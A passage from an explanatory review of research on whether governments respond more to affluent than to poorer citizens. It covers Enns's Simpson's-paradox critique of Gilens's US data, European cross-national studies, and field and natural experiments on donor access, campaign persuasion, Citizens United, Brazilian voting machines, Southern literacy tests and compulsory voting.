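A researcher who looks only at preference gaps would drop A and D. Before the shift, going from B to C, support rises by 40 points among the poor and falls by 40 points among the rich. These changes cancel out, so the chance of adoption stays at 50 percent and β is zero for both groups. The researcher would therefore find no influence, even though 10 more points of support from either group would add 5 points to a policy's chance of adoption.

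After the shift, the chance falls by 30 points as the poor's support rises by 40, so β is −0.75 for the poor and +0.75 for the rich. The researcher would conclude that policymakers obey the rich and do the opposite of what the poor want, even though policymakers still weigh the two groups equally.

The example can be extended with policy E, which 50 percent of the poor and 90 percent of the rich favour, and policy F, with those figures reversed. With the same 15-point shifts, E has an 85 percent chance of adoption and F has a 55 percent chance. The rich like B and E more than the poor do, and from B to E both support among the poor and the chance of adoption rise by 20 points. The same is true from C to F, which the poor like more. β for the poor is therefore 1 within each pair, but −0.4 across all four policies.

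This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Enns attributes it to a combination of three features of Gilens's data. First, the proposals that the poor like more than the affluent do and the ones they like less cover different ranges of support among the poor. If the poor like a proposal at least 10 points more, it must have more than 10 percent support among them, and if they like it at least 10 points less, it cannot have more than 90 percent. Second, proposals that the affluent like more outnumber those that the poor like more. Third, the government was more likely to adopt the proposals that the affluent liked more, even at the same level of support. Together, these features make the overall line flatter for the poor and steeper for the affluent.

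### Testing the mistake

To test whether this could explain Gilens's result, Enns simulated 1,000 datasets with the same averages, ranges and correlations as Gilens's data. He gave both groups the same true β, 0.164, and kept the higher baseline for proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did. When he applied Gilens's method, the typical estimate of β was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found.

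He then corrected for the paradox in the real data in two ways. In the first, called matching, he discarded proposals until those the affluent liked more and those the poor liked more had the same spread of support. In the second, he added a group intercept, a term that gives proposals the affluent like more their own baseline.

| Analysis of proposals with a gap | β for the poor | β for the affluent |
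|---|---|---|
| Gilens's original estimates | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated equal influence, Gilens's method | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Real data after matching | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Real data with a group intercept | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Enns also points out that studying preference gaps makes other groups look powerless. Researchers who applied the method to men and women found that women's wishes had no relationship with policy, or even a negative one. When Enns applied it to party supporters, he found that policy did not respond to Democrats or independents. Women are more than half the population and vote at higher rates than men, so it would be odd if politicians had ignored them completely. After either correction, the evidence that politicians ignored women disappeared.

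Enns shows that the corrected estimates don't prove that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. He applied the matching to three simulated countries. The estimates for the poor and the affluent were 0.31 and 0.32 when only the affluent had influence, 0.31 and 0.31 when only the poor did, and 0.30 and 0.34 when both had equal influence.

In the example above, the poor's support is 40 points below the rich's on both B and E, so the two rise together. If policymakers followed only the rich, the policies' chances of adoption would be 70 and 90 percent, and β for the poor would still be 1. Once the researcher has separated the policies by which group likes them more, the two groups' wishes move together so closely that they can't tell from the data which group the government is following.

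Simpson's paradox in this form does not affect the 2014 equation, because Gilens and Page included every proposal. But Enns found that the equation's results changed a great deal with the assumed size of the shared survey error, and he thinks Gilens and Page's figure for this error was too high. Gilens and Page acknowledged that the estimates were implausible without any correction. The contrast between 0.03 and 0.76 therefore depends on a quantity that nobody knows precisely. Enns concludes that Gilens's data cannot show whether policymakers ignore the poor and the middle or listen to them.

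Enns thinks the data are good enough to compare the general public with interest groups, because the two often want different things. He scaled each variable to run from 0, the least support in the data, to 1, the most. The estimates were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The estimated odds of adoption were therefore about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular, and about 11 times as high for the proposal business groups liked most as for the one they liked least. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant.

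That is decent evidence that something connected with public opinion affects policy, even after accounting for organised business, but not that ordinary people's views do. The general public's support has a correlation of 0.95 with that of the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would also appear to follow the public. Enns's argument about income groups also applies to his own estimate.

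Gilens and Page do not seem to have published a reply to Enns's article. Enns thanks Gilens for comments on it, and the two reactions posted on the journal's page are by other people.

### Is a better starting chance an advantage?

One inequality remains after correcting for the paradox. At a given level of support among the poor, the odds that the government adopted a proposal were about three times as high when the affluent liked it more than the poor did as when the poor liked it more. Gelman told Enns that this sounded "pretty close to the general understanding" of Gilens's work, and asked whether the political conclusions had really changed.

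Enns replied that a higher α differs from a higher β and would need a different explanation. Politicians don't have detailed figures on how much more one income group likes a proposal than another, and if they did, he would expect them to look for proposals with broad support. He also doubts that the higher α is an advantage. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million. The affluent liked this proposal more, so it started with a better chance of being adopted, although most of them didn't want it. In 1995, 81 percent of the affluent and 94 percent of the poor supported government help for students who couldn't afford college. The poor liked this proposal more, so it started with a worse chance, although most of the affluent wanted it.

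Enns gives eight such examples, and in all of them most of the poor and most of the affluent are on the same side. Because the two groups win or lose together on these proposals, the examples are weak tests of whether one has an advantage over the other. Proposals like B and C, on which the groups disagree, are better tests. There, the shift takes the affluent from winning half the time to winning 65 percent of the time. Enns asked whether this was an advantage, and one reader of Gelman's blog replied that it obviously was.

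The source of the shift is harder to determine. The chances after the shift in the example (20, 65, 35 and 80 percent) would be exactly the same if there were no outside cause and policymakers gave the rich seven times as much weight as the poor. For policy B, that gives ⅞ × 70 + ⅛ × 30 = 65. Enns's simulation likewise counts as "equal influence" only if something other than the affluent causes the extra chance for proposals that the affluent like more. If the affluent cause it, he has built unequal influence into the simulation.

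One feature of the real data favours Enns. Among proposals with the same support from the affluent, those that the poor liked less had about twice the odds of passing. If policymakers gave both groups even a little weight, support from the poor would have helped a proposal. Either survey error is distorting the figures or others are influencing policy, such as business lobbies, the superrich or the politicians themselves. Enns quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who suggested that proposals popular with the poor may face "a more challenging political environment". In a comment on the article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius added that nearly all members of Congress are in the top tenth by income and may share the views of their class.

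In that case the affluent would often get what they want by luck, in Barry's sense, because people with real power happen to agree with them. The poor would have an equally strong complaint about the results, but the remedy would be different, because making politicians listen less to affluent voters would do little if the politicians already shared those voters' views.

### Votes in Congress and in California

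Other researchers study how individual legislators vote rather than using Gilens's data. They compare opinion across states or districts, which gives them many cases for each decision instead of one. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that US senators' votes followed the views of their richer constituents more than those of their poorer ones. His results for the House of Representatives were less clear, and he wrote that he could not rule out equal responsiveness. Yosef Bhatti and Erikson repeated the Senate analysis with two much larger surveys and did not find a difference between income groups.

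Geography may also have produced part of the pattern. Gelman and his colleagues had earlier found that the differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of upper-income voters much better than those of lower-income voters. A senator's votes could then correlate closely with the views of affluent voters in the state even if the senator paid them no special attention.

Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington used real votes instead of surveys. For 77 issues on which Californians had voted directly, they compared the results in the state's richest and poorest neighbourhoods with state legislators' votes on the same proposals. They found no sign that "less income means less representation". This method avoids the problem of survey wording, but people in a neighbourhood differ in income, and a poor neighbourhood's result includes only the people who voted. Studies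 of legislators' votes also miss bills that leaders never bring to a vote. Even so, these findings make it hard to believe that poorer Americans have no influence, though they are consistent with a moderate advantage for the better off.

### The missing superrich

Gilens's data place the affluent at the 90th percentile of household income, which was about $155,400 in 2022. Enns uses a salary schedule to show that two teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that much. Page and Gilens wrote in 2017 that they suspected much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, who can give politicians thousands or millions of dollars. On this view, the affluent appear influential because they share the preferences of these much richer people.

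In 2013, Page, Bartels and Jason Seawright reported on a rare survey of wealthy people, using a random sample of rich Chicago-area residents whose median wealth was $7.5 million and whose average was about $14 million. Enns compared this group's answers with the general public's on 66 policy questions and found a correlation of 0.67, much lower than the 0.94 between middle-income and affluent people in Gilens's data.

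These two numbers limit how well the affluent can stand in for the very rich. If one group's views have correlations of a and b with those of two other groups, the correlation between those two can't exceed ab + √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²). With a = 0.94 and b = 0.67, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be at most 0.88. If the correlations from the two sets of questions are comparable, the affluent must resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich. Enns tried to simulate affluent people who were closer to the very rich than to the middle and found it mathematically impossible.

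If the correlation were 0.88, the preferences of the affluent would still be a fairly good guide to those of the very rich, though the true figure could be much lower. The Chicago survey covers one metropolitan area, and a billionaire has more than 130 times as much money as its typical respondent. If billionaires do shape national policy, Gilens's equation can't isolate their influence, which would appear as unexplained variation, a higher α for the proposals they favour, or a higher β for whichever income group happens to agree with them.

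## The same comparison in Europe and across countries

Election campaigns in countries such as Germany and Sweden cost much less than American ones and run mostly on public money. Unions are also stronger there, turnout is higher and incomes are more equal. If affluent Americans get their way because of campaign money, weak unions or low turnout, we would expect European governments to treat rich and poor more evenly.

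### A small gap in thirty countries

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, examined about 3,000 policy proposals from thirty European countries between 1978 and 2017. They took the proposals from international surveys of about two million people, and research assistants checked whether each government had made the change within five years. If 60 percent of a group wanted a change, the group's congruence on that proposal was 60 percent if the government made the change and 40 percent if it did not.

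Average congruence was 53.7 percent for the poorest fifth of people, 55.1 percent for the middle three-fifths and 57.1 percent for the richest fifth. The richest fifth had higher congruence than the poorest on 64 percent of the proposals, and the gap between them was 2 to 5 percentage points in most countries. Congruence varied more by country than by income. Among poor people in Denmark and Portugal it was about 58 percent, slightly above the average for rich people across Europe.

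Persson and Sundell did not select proposals by preference gap for this calculation, so Simpson's paradox does not affect it. But some of the rich group's edge may come from wanting less change. On average, 48.0 percent of the rich and 51.3 percent of the poor supported a proposal. If governments had passed a third of proposals, as in Gilens's American data, and picked them at random, congruence would be 50.7 percent for the rich and 49.6 percent for the poor. That difference is about a third of the actual gap. For the rest of the gap to arise, governments must have tended to choose proposals that the rich liked relatively well, though not necessarily because the rich liked them.

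Persson and Sundell also counted how often policy matched each group's majority view, which was 51 percent of the time for the middle, 48 percent for the rich and 40 percent for the poor. They trust this count less, because small changes in a question's wording can push a group above or below 50 percent. The poor come last on both measures, but whether the rich do better than the middle depends on the measure.

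They then tested whether the gap was related to income inequality, campaign finance rules, union membership or turnout, and found no statistically significant relationship with any of them. These tests are fairly weak. The only campaign finance rule they measured was whether campaigns had to disclose donations, and the estimate for inequality is very imprecise. On the Gini index, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), a rise from 0.25 to 0.35 could plausibly go with anything from a 3.5-point narrowing of the gap to a 2.2-point widening. The whole gap is only 3.4 points, so inequality might still matter a lot. Stronger evidence comes from countries with cheap, publicly funded campaigns. The gap exists there too, so American-style campaign money can't be its only cause.

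### Why the choice of equation matters

Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, collected 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies of the United States and other rich democracies. Most of these studies found that responsiveness rose with income. Elkjær and Klitgaard also compared the estimates for different income groups within each statistical model.

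| Groups compared | Rich favoured | Other group favoured | Roughly equal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor | about 67% | 12% | 5% | 18% |
| Rich and middle | about 60% | about 10% | 15% | 14% |

In almost a third of the comparisons between rich and poor, the estimate was positive for the rich and negative for the poor, as if governments did the opposite of what poor people wanted. This is odd, because the two groups mostly agree. The main cause was the choice of equation. The probability of this result was 8 percent when researchers gave each group its own equation and 59 percent when they put both groups into one.

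Survey error could produce this difference. Suppose rich and poor people want exactly the same things and the government does them. The rich follow politics closely and give pollsters accurate answers, while the poor's answers contain some random error. A single equation that includes both groups will attribute all the influence to the rich, because the poor's answers add no information once the rich's are known. Separate equations for each group would show policy following both, though the poor a little less closely. But separate equations would also make a government that obeyed only the rich appear to respond to the poor, if the two groups wanted similar things.

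Elkjær and Klitgaard tried to find out which kind of equation was misleading. They reasoned that if combined equations measure real influence, the choice of equation should matter less in Europe, where welfare states serve poorer people better. It mattered just as much there as in the United States, so they suspect a statistical problem. Their reasoning assumes that poor Europeans do have more influence than poor Americans, which is part of what the research is meant to establish.

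Surprisingly, European studies found larger gaps between rich and poor than American ones. The extreme result appeared in about 7 out of 10 comparisons outside the United States and 3 out of 10 inside it, while the gap between the rich and the middle was almost the same in both. European researchers use combined equations more often, which probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't explain why poor Europeans appear no better represented than poor Americans.

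The review also provides a rough test of two earlier theories. Downs's argument about the cost of information suggests that the rich should do best on technical questions that few people follow, and Lindblom's argument about investment suggests the same for economic questions. Elkjær and Klitgaard found no significant difference between specific policies and broad measures of policy, or between economic and other issues. This counts somewhat against both theories, although some specific policies, such as same-sex marriage, are very well known.

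### Does the middle class decide how much to redistribute?

Elkjær and the political economist Torben Iversen argue that most researchers study the wrong thing when they ask whether people want a change and whether policy then changes. WEALTHPOL illustrates the problem using the example of government spending over the business cycle. Suppose the middle class decides how generous the welfare state is over the long run, but in a recession the government temporarily spends more to support the economy. Affluent people, being better informed, are more likely to see the need for this and tell pollsters so. The government will then seem to follow the affluent from year to year, even though the middle class sets the overall level.

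Elkjær and Iversen found that, in 21 democracies, short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the affluent, while the long-run level of spending was most closely related to middle-class support for redistribution.

Larry Bartels, whose work on the US Senate the previous section described, reached a very different conclusion in a study of affluent democracies, most of them European. He found that the rich had an outsized influence on social spending, which often moved against the wishes of the poor. He also reanalysed Elkjær and Iversen's data, adding a measure of which parties had governed each country. The new equation fitted the data much better, and the apparent effect of middle-class opinion disappeared. The equation would hide any influence middle-class voters had through choosing those parties, but Bartels found that middle-class opinion explained little of who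 governed. Elkjær and Iversen reply that the middle class still stands out when they use the method Bartels prefers. With only 21 countries to compare, reasonable choices about the equation can change the answer.

Elkjær and Iversen also studied taxes and benefits without using opinion surveys. In eighteen democracies since the 1970s, the net transfer to a middle-income household, including services such as health care and schooling, was worth on average about 5 percent of the income of a household in the top tenth. That percentage stayed level or rose slightly while top incomes grew much faster than others. If the extra money had given the rich more power over taxes, the percentage should have fallen. The United States did worse on a related measure. Average incomes there, counting benefits and public services, grew by 77 percent between 1980 and 2016, but the incomes of the poorest fifth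 grew by only 33 percent.

These figures are good evidence that the middle class has kept its share of what governments redistribute, but weaker evidence that it has power, because programmes that earlier governments created can continue for decades without anyone winning a new argument about them.

### Left and right governments

The political scientist Ruben Mathisen and his colleagues combined 1,958 proposals from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden to test whether it matters who governs. For each proposal, they calculated the share of cabinet posts that Social Democratic and Green parties held around the time. The table gives the estimated rise in the chance of adoption, in percentage points, for every 10 points by which affluent support exceeded middle-income support.

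| Country | No left-wing ministers | Only left-wing ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21 | 11 |
| Netherlands | 15 | 2 |
| Sweden | 9 | 1 |
| Norway | −2 | 14 |

The difference between left and right is statistically significant only in Sweden and Norway. The Dutch figure for an all-left cabinet is a projection, because left-wing parties held only about a quarter of cabinet posts on average.

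Norway's result is the reverse of what most theories of party politics predict, but the reversal disappeared when Mathisen and colleagues looked only at economic and welfare issues. On these issues, they also found that right-leaning governments mainly followed the affluent before 1998 while left-leaning ones did not, and that the two were about the same from 1998 on. This fits the common view that social democratic parties moved towards the market in the 1990s. But the German data begin only in 1998, and Germany has the largest affluent advantage of the four countries, so some of the change may come from adding Germany.

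Left-wing Swedish governments responded almost equally to affluent and middle-income people, but not much to either group. A 10-point rise in both groups' support for a policy was associated with a rise of less than one point in its chance of adoption.

### How far the 2026 criticism reaches

According to Enns, Wouter Schakel's Dutch study and Mathisen's earlier Norwegian study chose proposals based on how far income groups' preferences differed, as Gilens did. Mathisen and colleagues did the same in one part of their four-country study. They found that policy did not respond at all to the poor or the middle when their preferences differed from those of the affluent by 10 points or more. Simpson's paradox could produce these results even if every group had equal influence.

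Their table on left and right governments uses all the proposals, but it depends on a gap variable, which is the affluent group's support minus the middle's. Schakel, Brian Burgoon and Armen Hakhverdian used a similar variable in a cross-national study of welfare policy. Enns devotes a part of his supplement to the problems with such variables. Some simple algebra shows one of them. If H is support among the affluent and M is support among the middle, the equation is

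Y = α + cM + g(H − M), which is the same as Y = α + (c − g)M + gH.

So the gap variable only rewrites the combined equation. For the four countries together, with no left-wing ministers, c is 0.30 and g is 1.16, so the slope for the middle is 0.30 − 1.16 = −0.86. This means that 10 more points of support from the middle would lower a proposal's chance of adoption by about 9 points. Mathisen and colleagues had seen negative slopes like this when they put two groups in one equation, and thought survey error had probably caused them. They adopted the gap variable to solve the problem, but the same distortion is still in g. Their comparison of left and right governments is more reliable than their estimate of the affluent advantage, provided the distortion is about equally large under both.

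Bartels also objects to selecting proposals by gap, because he sees no reason to think it removes the bias that comes from studying one group at a time. He would rather put all the groups in one equation and accept imprecise estimates.

One result from the four countries avoids both problems. When Mathisen and colleagues used all the proposals and fitted a separate equation for each group, the slopes for the middle and the poor were about a half and a quarter of the slope for the affluent. European policy therefore followed affluent opinion more closely, as it did in the thirty-country study. Neither result shows that affluent people caused this pattern.

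### Voters, parties and politicians

Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, studying Germany, and Schakel, studying the Netherlands, got results very similar to Gilens's. They suggested that the poor might have less influence because they vote less, because few politicians come from poor backgrounds, or because interest groups favour the better off. Only Schakel tested these explanations, and Elkjær and Klitgaard call his evidence inconclusive.

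If many poor people don't vote, the deciding voter is richer than the median citizen, as in the five-voter example. This may explain why the poor do worse than the middle, but it is less likely to explain why the middle so often does worse than the rich. Yvette Peters and Sander Ensink estimated that responsiveness becomes unequal only when turnout falls below 40 percent, which did not happen in any country they studied. Persson and Sundell point out that governments might still respond more to voters than to nonvoters, but they couldn't test this because they had no data on who had voted.

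Some of the inequality is already present in party platforms before a government takes office, so it would remain even if parties kept all their promises. Schakel and Burgoon (2021), in *The party road to representation*, compared public opinion with party platforms in 39 democracies between 1985 and 2017, giving parties with more seats more weight. The platforms matched the wishes of richer people more closely than those of poorer people. Both left-wing and right-wing parties showed this pattern, though left-wing parties matched the poor better and the rich less well than right-wing parties did.

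It's also possible that politicians influence affluent people's opinions rather than the other way round. Affluent people pay more attention to politics, so they may learn which proposals are realistic and stop supporting the others. Mathisen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because before 1998 the affluent advantage on economic issues depended on which parties governed. It isn't clear why affluent people would take their opinions from right-wing governments but not from left-wing ones.

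The politicians' own backgrounds may matter more. Most members of parliament in these four countries are university-educated professionals with incomes in the top 20 or 30 percent, though few are multimillionaires. If they act on their own views, policy will tend to match affluent opinion even in a country with cheap campaigns and strong unions. This could also help explain why left-wing governments changed, since their parties' candidates have become more like those of other parties. Elkjær and Klitgaard object that the educated middle class is well represented in most European parliaments, so politicians' backgrounds cannot explain why middle-income people do so much worse than the rich.

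## Field and natural experiments on money, access and the vote

Because income groups mostly want the same things, opinion surveys and policy records cannot show which group a government follows. Experiments avoid this problem. In a field experiment, a researcher changes one thing at random in a real political setting. In a natural experiment, a law, a court or a shortage of equipment changes something in some places but not in very similar ones. Researchers have used both to study what donors get for their money and what governments do when poorer people's votes begin to count.

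### Who gets the meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2015), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, used a lobbying campaign's meeting requests to test whether donors get better access. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal American organisation with about 3.5 million members, was seeking support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked all 191 representatives of one party in the House who had not yet cosponsored the bill to meet some of its local members, or to send a member of staff.

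In each district, about a dozen CREDO members had agreed to attend, and all of them had given money to political campaigns. In its email, CREDO described the visitors as campaign donors to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents to the other 127. The rest of the email was identical, and CREDO's staff followed a script in all later messages.

| Who the office made available | Told "constituents" | Told "donors" |
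|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. The numbers are small. Eight of the 64 offices told that the attendees were donors offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 other offices. If the word "donors" had made no difference, a gap that large would have appeared by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the members themselves, where that probability is 7 percent.

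The email didn't say that the visitors had given anything to that particular representative. Kalla and Broockman point out that a donor who hands over a large cheque in person probably gets at least as much access. They cannot say why calling the visitors donors worked. The office may have hoped for a donation, or wanted to keep one from going to an opponent. It may also have assumed that donors know or care more about policy, which Mill might have thought a fair reason to listen. Whatever the reason, a group whose members can't afford to donate can't send the same signal.

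The advantage may not extend to every level of government. A later experiment using public-records requests to municipalities in five states did not find that donors got better treatment. Municipalities are legally required to answer records requests, while congressional offices can choose who gets a member's limited time.

### What campaign money does to voters

Politicians want donations mainly to pay for campaigns, yet campaigns seem to change few minds. In a typical persuasion experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters get its leaflets, phone calls or visits, and researchers then compare how those voters and the others intend to vote. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. The nine new experiments increased the evidence on personal contact about tenfold. Their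 best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people choose in a general election is zero.

There are some exceptions to the average. Contact long before election day can change people's minds when the effect is measured immediately, but the effect fades. Campaigns can also do better by first testing which voters they can persuade. Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the trade unions, ran early experiments to identify these voters and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have.

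Persuasion works better in primaries and ballot-measure votes, where voters can't rely on a party label, and this is the exception that matters most for political equality. In a general election, nearly all voters can learn most of what they want to know from the label, without any effort. Downs predicted this pattern when he argued that money gains influence from voters' ignorance. A wealthy donor should therefore get more influence per dollar in a low-profile primary than in a presidential election.

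Money could still matter in general elections even if the average effect is zero, because the experiments measure what a little more contact does to voters who have already heard a great deal from both sides. They don't show what would happen to a candidate with no money, or how many people never run because they can't raise any. Few of them tested television. In one that did, the political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues randomised when and where the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, advertised in early 2006. The advertisements had a large effect on voters' preferences, but most of it disappeared within about a week.

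Newer methods of persuasion may also work better than leaflets. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had people chat with a language model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The chats changed people's stated preferences more than campaign videos usually do, and also had a large effect on support for a ballot measure in Massachusetts. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study and read what the model wrote. Many voters would presumably ignore a chatbot, just as most throw leaflets away.

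### From access to policy

A meeting does little for a donor unless it affects what the representative does. Only nine of the 191 representatives in the CREDO experiment cosponsored the bill during the study. The proportion was the same whether or not the office had heard about donors, and the House never voted on the bill.

The experiment was far too small to detect an effect of access on policy, so it can't rule one out. The word "donors" raised the share of offices offering a top-level meeting by about 10 percentage points. If each such meeting made a representative 20 points more likely to cosponsor, which would be a large effect for half an hour's conversation, the donor group would have gained 2 points. That is roughly one extra cosponsor among 64 offices, too few to distinguish from chance.

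Most other research compares politicians' votes with the donations they received, which can overstate or understate money's influence. If donors give to politicians who already agree with them, donations will seem to have won votes that the donors would have had anyway. If they give mainly to wavering politicians, donations may change votes but appear to have no effect, since those politicians will still vote the donors' way less often than loyal ones. Kalla and Broockman cite a review that found more than three-quarters of the research on campaign finance inconclusive or contrary to expectations.

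The US Supreme Court created a better test in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), when it held that governments may not stop corporations and unions from spending their own money independently on elections. About half the states had banned such spending and had to stop enforcing their bans. Researchers can compare what happened in those states with what happened in the states that had no ban.

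Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams found that the Citizens United ruling raised Republicans' chance of winning a state house seat by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states. This doesn't show an effect on policy, since more Republican victories may not change the laws that companies care about.

Two later studies looked at the effect on state laws and reached different results. *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (2021), by Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, compared the affected states with a weighted mix of other states whose policies had followed a similar path before the ruling. The affected states moved towards policies that favour corporations, but did not change course on issues that hardly affect corporations. *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2023), by Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah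 Robinson, did not find a meaningful effect on tax rates, tax breaks for individual firms or tax revenue ten years after the ruling.

Companies care a great deal about taxes, so the second result is evidence against the view that campaign spending buys policy. Lindblom's theory suggests one way to reconcile the two. A state that fears losing employers may already tax them about as lightly as it can, so campaign spending can't lower their taxes much further. Gilens and his colleagues may also have measured the effect of something other than the ruling. Republicans won control of many state legislatures in November 2010, and if their gains were larger in the affected states for unrelated reasons, policies there would have moved the same way.

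Neither study provides much evidence about the superrich. Individuals could already spend unlimited sums of their own on elections before 2010. A related ruling that year led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs can operate in federal elections in every state, so comparing states cannot show their effects, including in the 2026 midterm elections, which the next section covers.

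The evidence that donating brings access is better than the evidence that it changes policy. Access is still a form of unequal influence, because officials who spend time with donors have less time for everyone else, and a problem that no senior official has heard about is unlikely to reach the agenda.

### Voting machines in Brazil

Experiments on the vote come closer to measuring policy, because some changes in who can vote have been very large. One of these changes, in Brazil, began as a way to count ballots faster. Until 1994, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot with only written instructions, although 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998, a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. Election officials threw out any ballot they couldn't match to a candidate.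 In some elections, more than a quarter of the votes for state legislators didn't count, apparently mostly because of mistakes.

Electronic machines made voting much easier. Voters typed a number on a keypad like a telephone's, and the candidate's photograph appeared on the screen. If the number was invalid, the machine displayed an error message. In 1998 there were not enough machines for the whole country, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compared municipalities just above and just below that cutoff, which were otherwise alike.

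The machines raised the share of ballots that counted by about 12 percentage points but did not change turnout. That share did not jump at the cutoff in 1994, when every municipality used paper, or in 2002, when every municipality used machines. The gain was about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low. These people already had the right to vote, so the machines left their de jure power unchanged but gave effect to votes that the paper ballot had wasted.

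To test whether the machines changed policy, Fujiwara used differences in how quickly states adopted them. Suppose that 80 percent of voters in state A live in municipalities above the line, but only 20 percent in state B. A then gets most of its machines in 1998 and B in 2002. If the machines cause governments to spend more on health care, spending should grow faster in A after the 1998 election and faster in B after 2002. If A were simply richer or better run, its spending growth would not fall behind B's on exactly that schedule.

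Health spending followed this pattern. Switching a whole state from paper to machines raised health care's share of the state budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years. That is a large increase from 7.9 percent in the 1995–1998 term, before the machines arrived. In the example, A's share would rise by 2.7 points and then 0.7, and B's by 0.7 and then 2.7. Poorer Brazilians depend on free public clinics, while the quarter of the population with access to private care is mostly better off. Among mothers without primary schooling, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points, though this estimate is imprecise, and the share of low-weight births fell by half a point. Mothers with more schooling saw no such improvement.

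Total state spending did not change significantly, although the median voter theory predicts that governments will grow when poorer people join the electorate. This is a weak test of the theory, because the federal government sets Brazil's income tax and runs most cash benefits, so the states could mainly shift money between categories. Spending on administration and planning, the only other category that clearly changed, fell. Fujiwara notes that this may mean less waste, or cuts to projects that the accounts don't list separately.

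There are only 27 states, and the machines affected fraud as well as the ballot paper. *Free or fair elections?*, another study of the same reform, describes how officials could add votes to the tally sheets after the polls closed, which the machines prevented. The machines also made voting more than once a relatively more attractive way to cheat. Some of the change in spending may therefore have come from a more honest count. Either way, the ballots of people with little schooling had more effect on the result than before.

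### The end of literacy tests

In the American South, officials deliberately kept black citizens from voting. Seven southern states required people to pass a literacy test to register, and white registrars decided who had passed. At a federal commission's hearings in Alabama in 1958, 33 black residents complained that registrars had turned them away. Twenty-six of them had finished high school, and six had doctorates. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the tests. Between 1964 and 1968, black registration rose from about 34 to 57 percent in the seven states, compared with a rise from 60 to 71 percent in the four southern states without tests.

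Cascio and Washington (2012), in *Valuing the Vote*, studied state aid to counties, nearly three-quarters of it for education. Abolishing literacy tests for voters should have mattered more in counties with more black residents. But these counties might have gained aid in the 1960s anyway, for instance because of school desegregation or civil rights campaigns. So they compared the gains of mostly black and mostly white counties in states that had used the tests with those of similar counties in states that had not.

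For every 10 additional points of black population in a county, state money per resident grew about 5 percent more over the next decade and a half in the states that had used literacy tests than in the others. In Georgia, it would therefore grow about 15 percent more in a county where 40 percent of residents were black than in one where 10 percent were, beyond any difference between such counties in Tennessee, which had no test. For the average county in the seven states that had used tests, the increase was 12.4 percent. These figures come from a draft, but the published *Valuing the Vote* (2014) reports the same pattern.

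White politicians directed the money, because the South had no black governors in this period and very few black state legislators. But they now had a new reason to care about black voters. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, said in 1971 that "Alabama belongs to us all". Whether or not he had changed his mind, black Alabamians now had some power in Barry's terms, because politicians who had ignored them when they couldn't vote began to compete for their support.

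Black voters were still a minority in every southern state, like the minority that always loses in Ingham and Kolodny's example. They gained anyway because a budget can be divided, so a governor can pave roads in both black and white neighbourhoods and win votes in both. The vote alone would probably have helped them less on an issue where one side had to lose.

County records don't give turnout by race, so Cascio and Washington cannot show directly that new black voters caused the change. But turnout rose most in the counties whose funding rose most, and a 10 percent increase in turnout went with an increase of about 10 percent in state money. Federal aid to poor schools, which also began in 1965, might explain some of the pattern, since part of it passed through state budgets. The results held after controlling for child poverty, which largely determined each county's share of that aid.

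### Making everyone vote

Median voter theory predicts lower taxes when the poorest people don't vote. Compulsory voting should therefore raise taxes, and several places introduced it when richer people voted much more than poorer ones.

Australia's states made voting compulsory one by one in the first half of the twentieth century. Fowler (2013), in *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout*, compared states that had adopted it with states that had not yet. Turnout rose by 24 percentage points, and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats rose by 7 to 10 points. Fowler also found that Australia's spending on pensions grew more than that of comparable countries after the national government made voting compulsory. The pension result depends on a single country, which may have had other reasons to spend more on pensions.

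Parties can change their platforms when the electorate changes, which makes election results hard to interpret. Swiss referendums avoid this problem because every part of the country votes on the same proposal on the same day. From 1925 to 1948, with a break during the Second World War, the canton of Vaud fined people who did not vote in federal referendums. The fine was two francs, a little more than an unskilled worker earned in an hour, and police collected it at people's homes.

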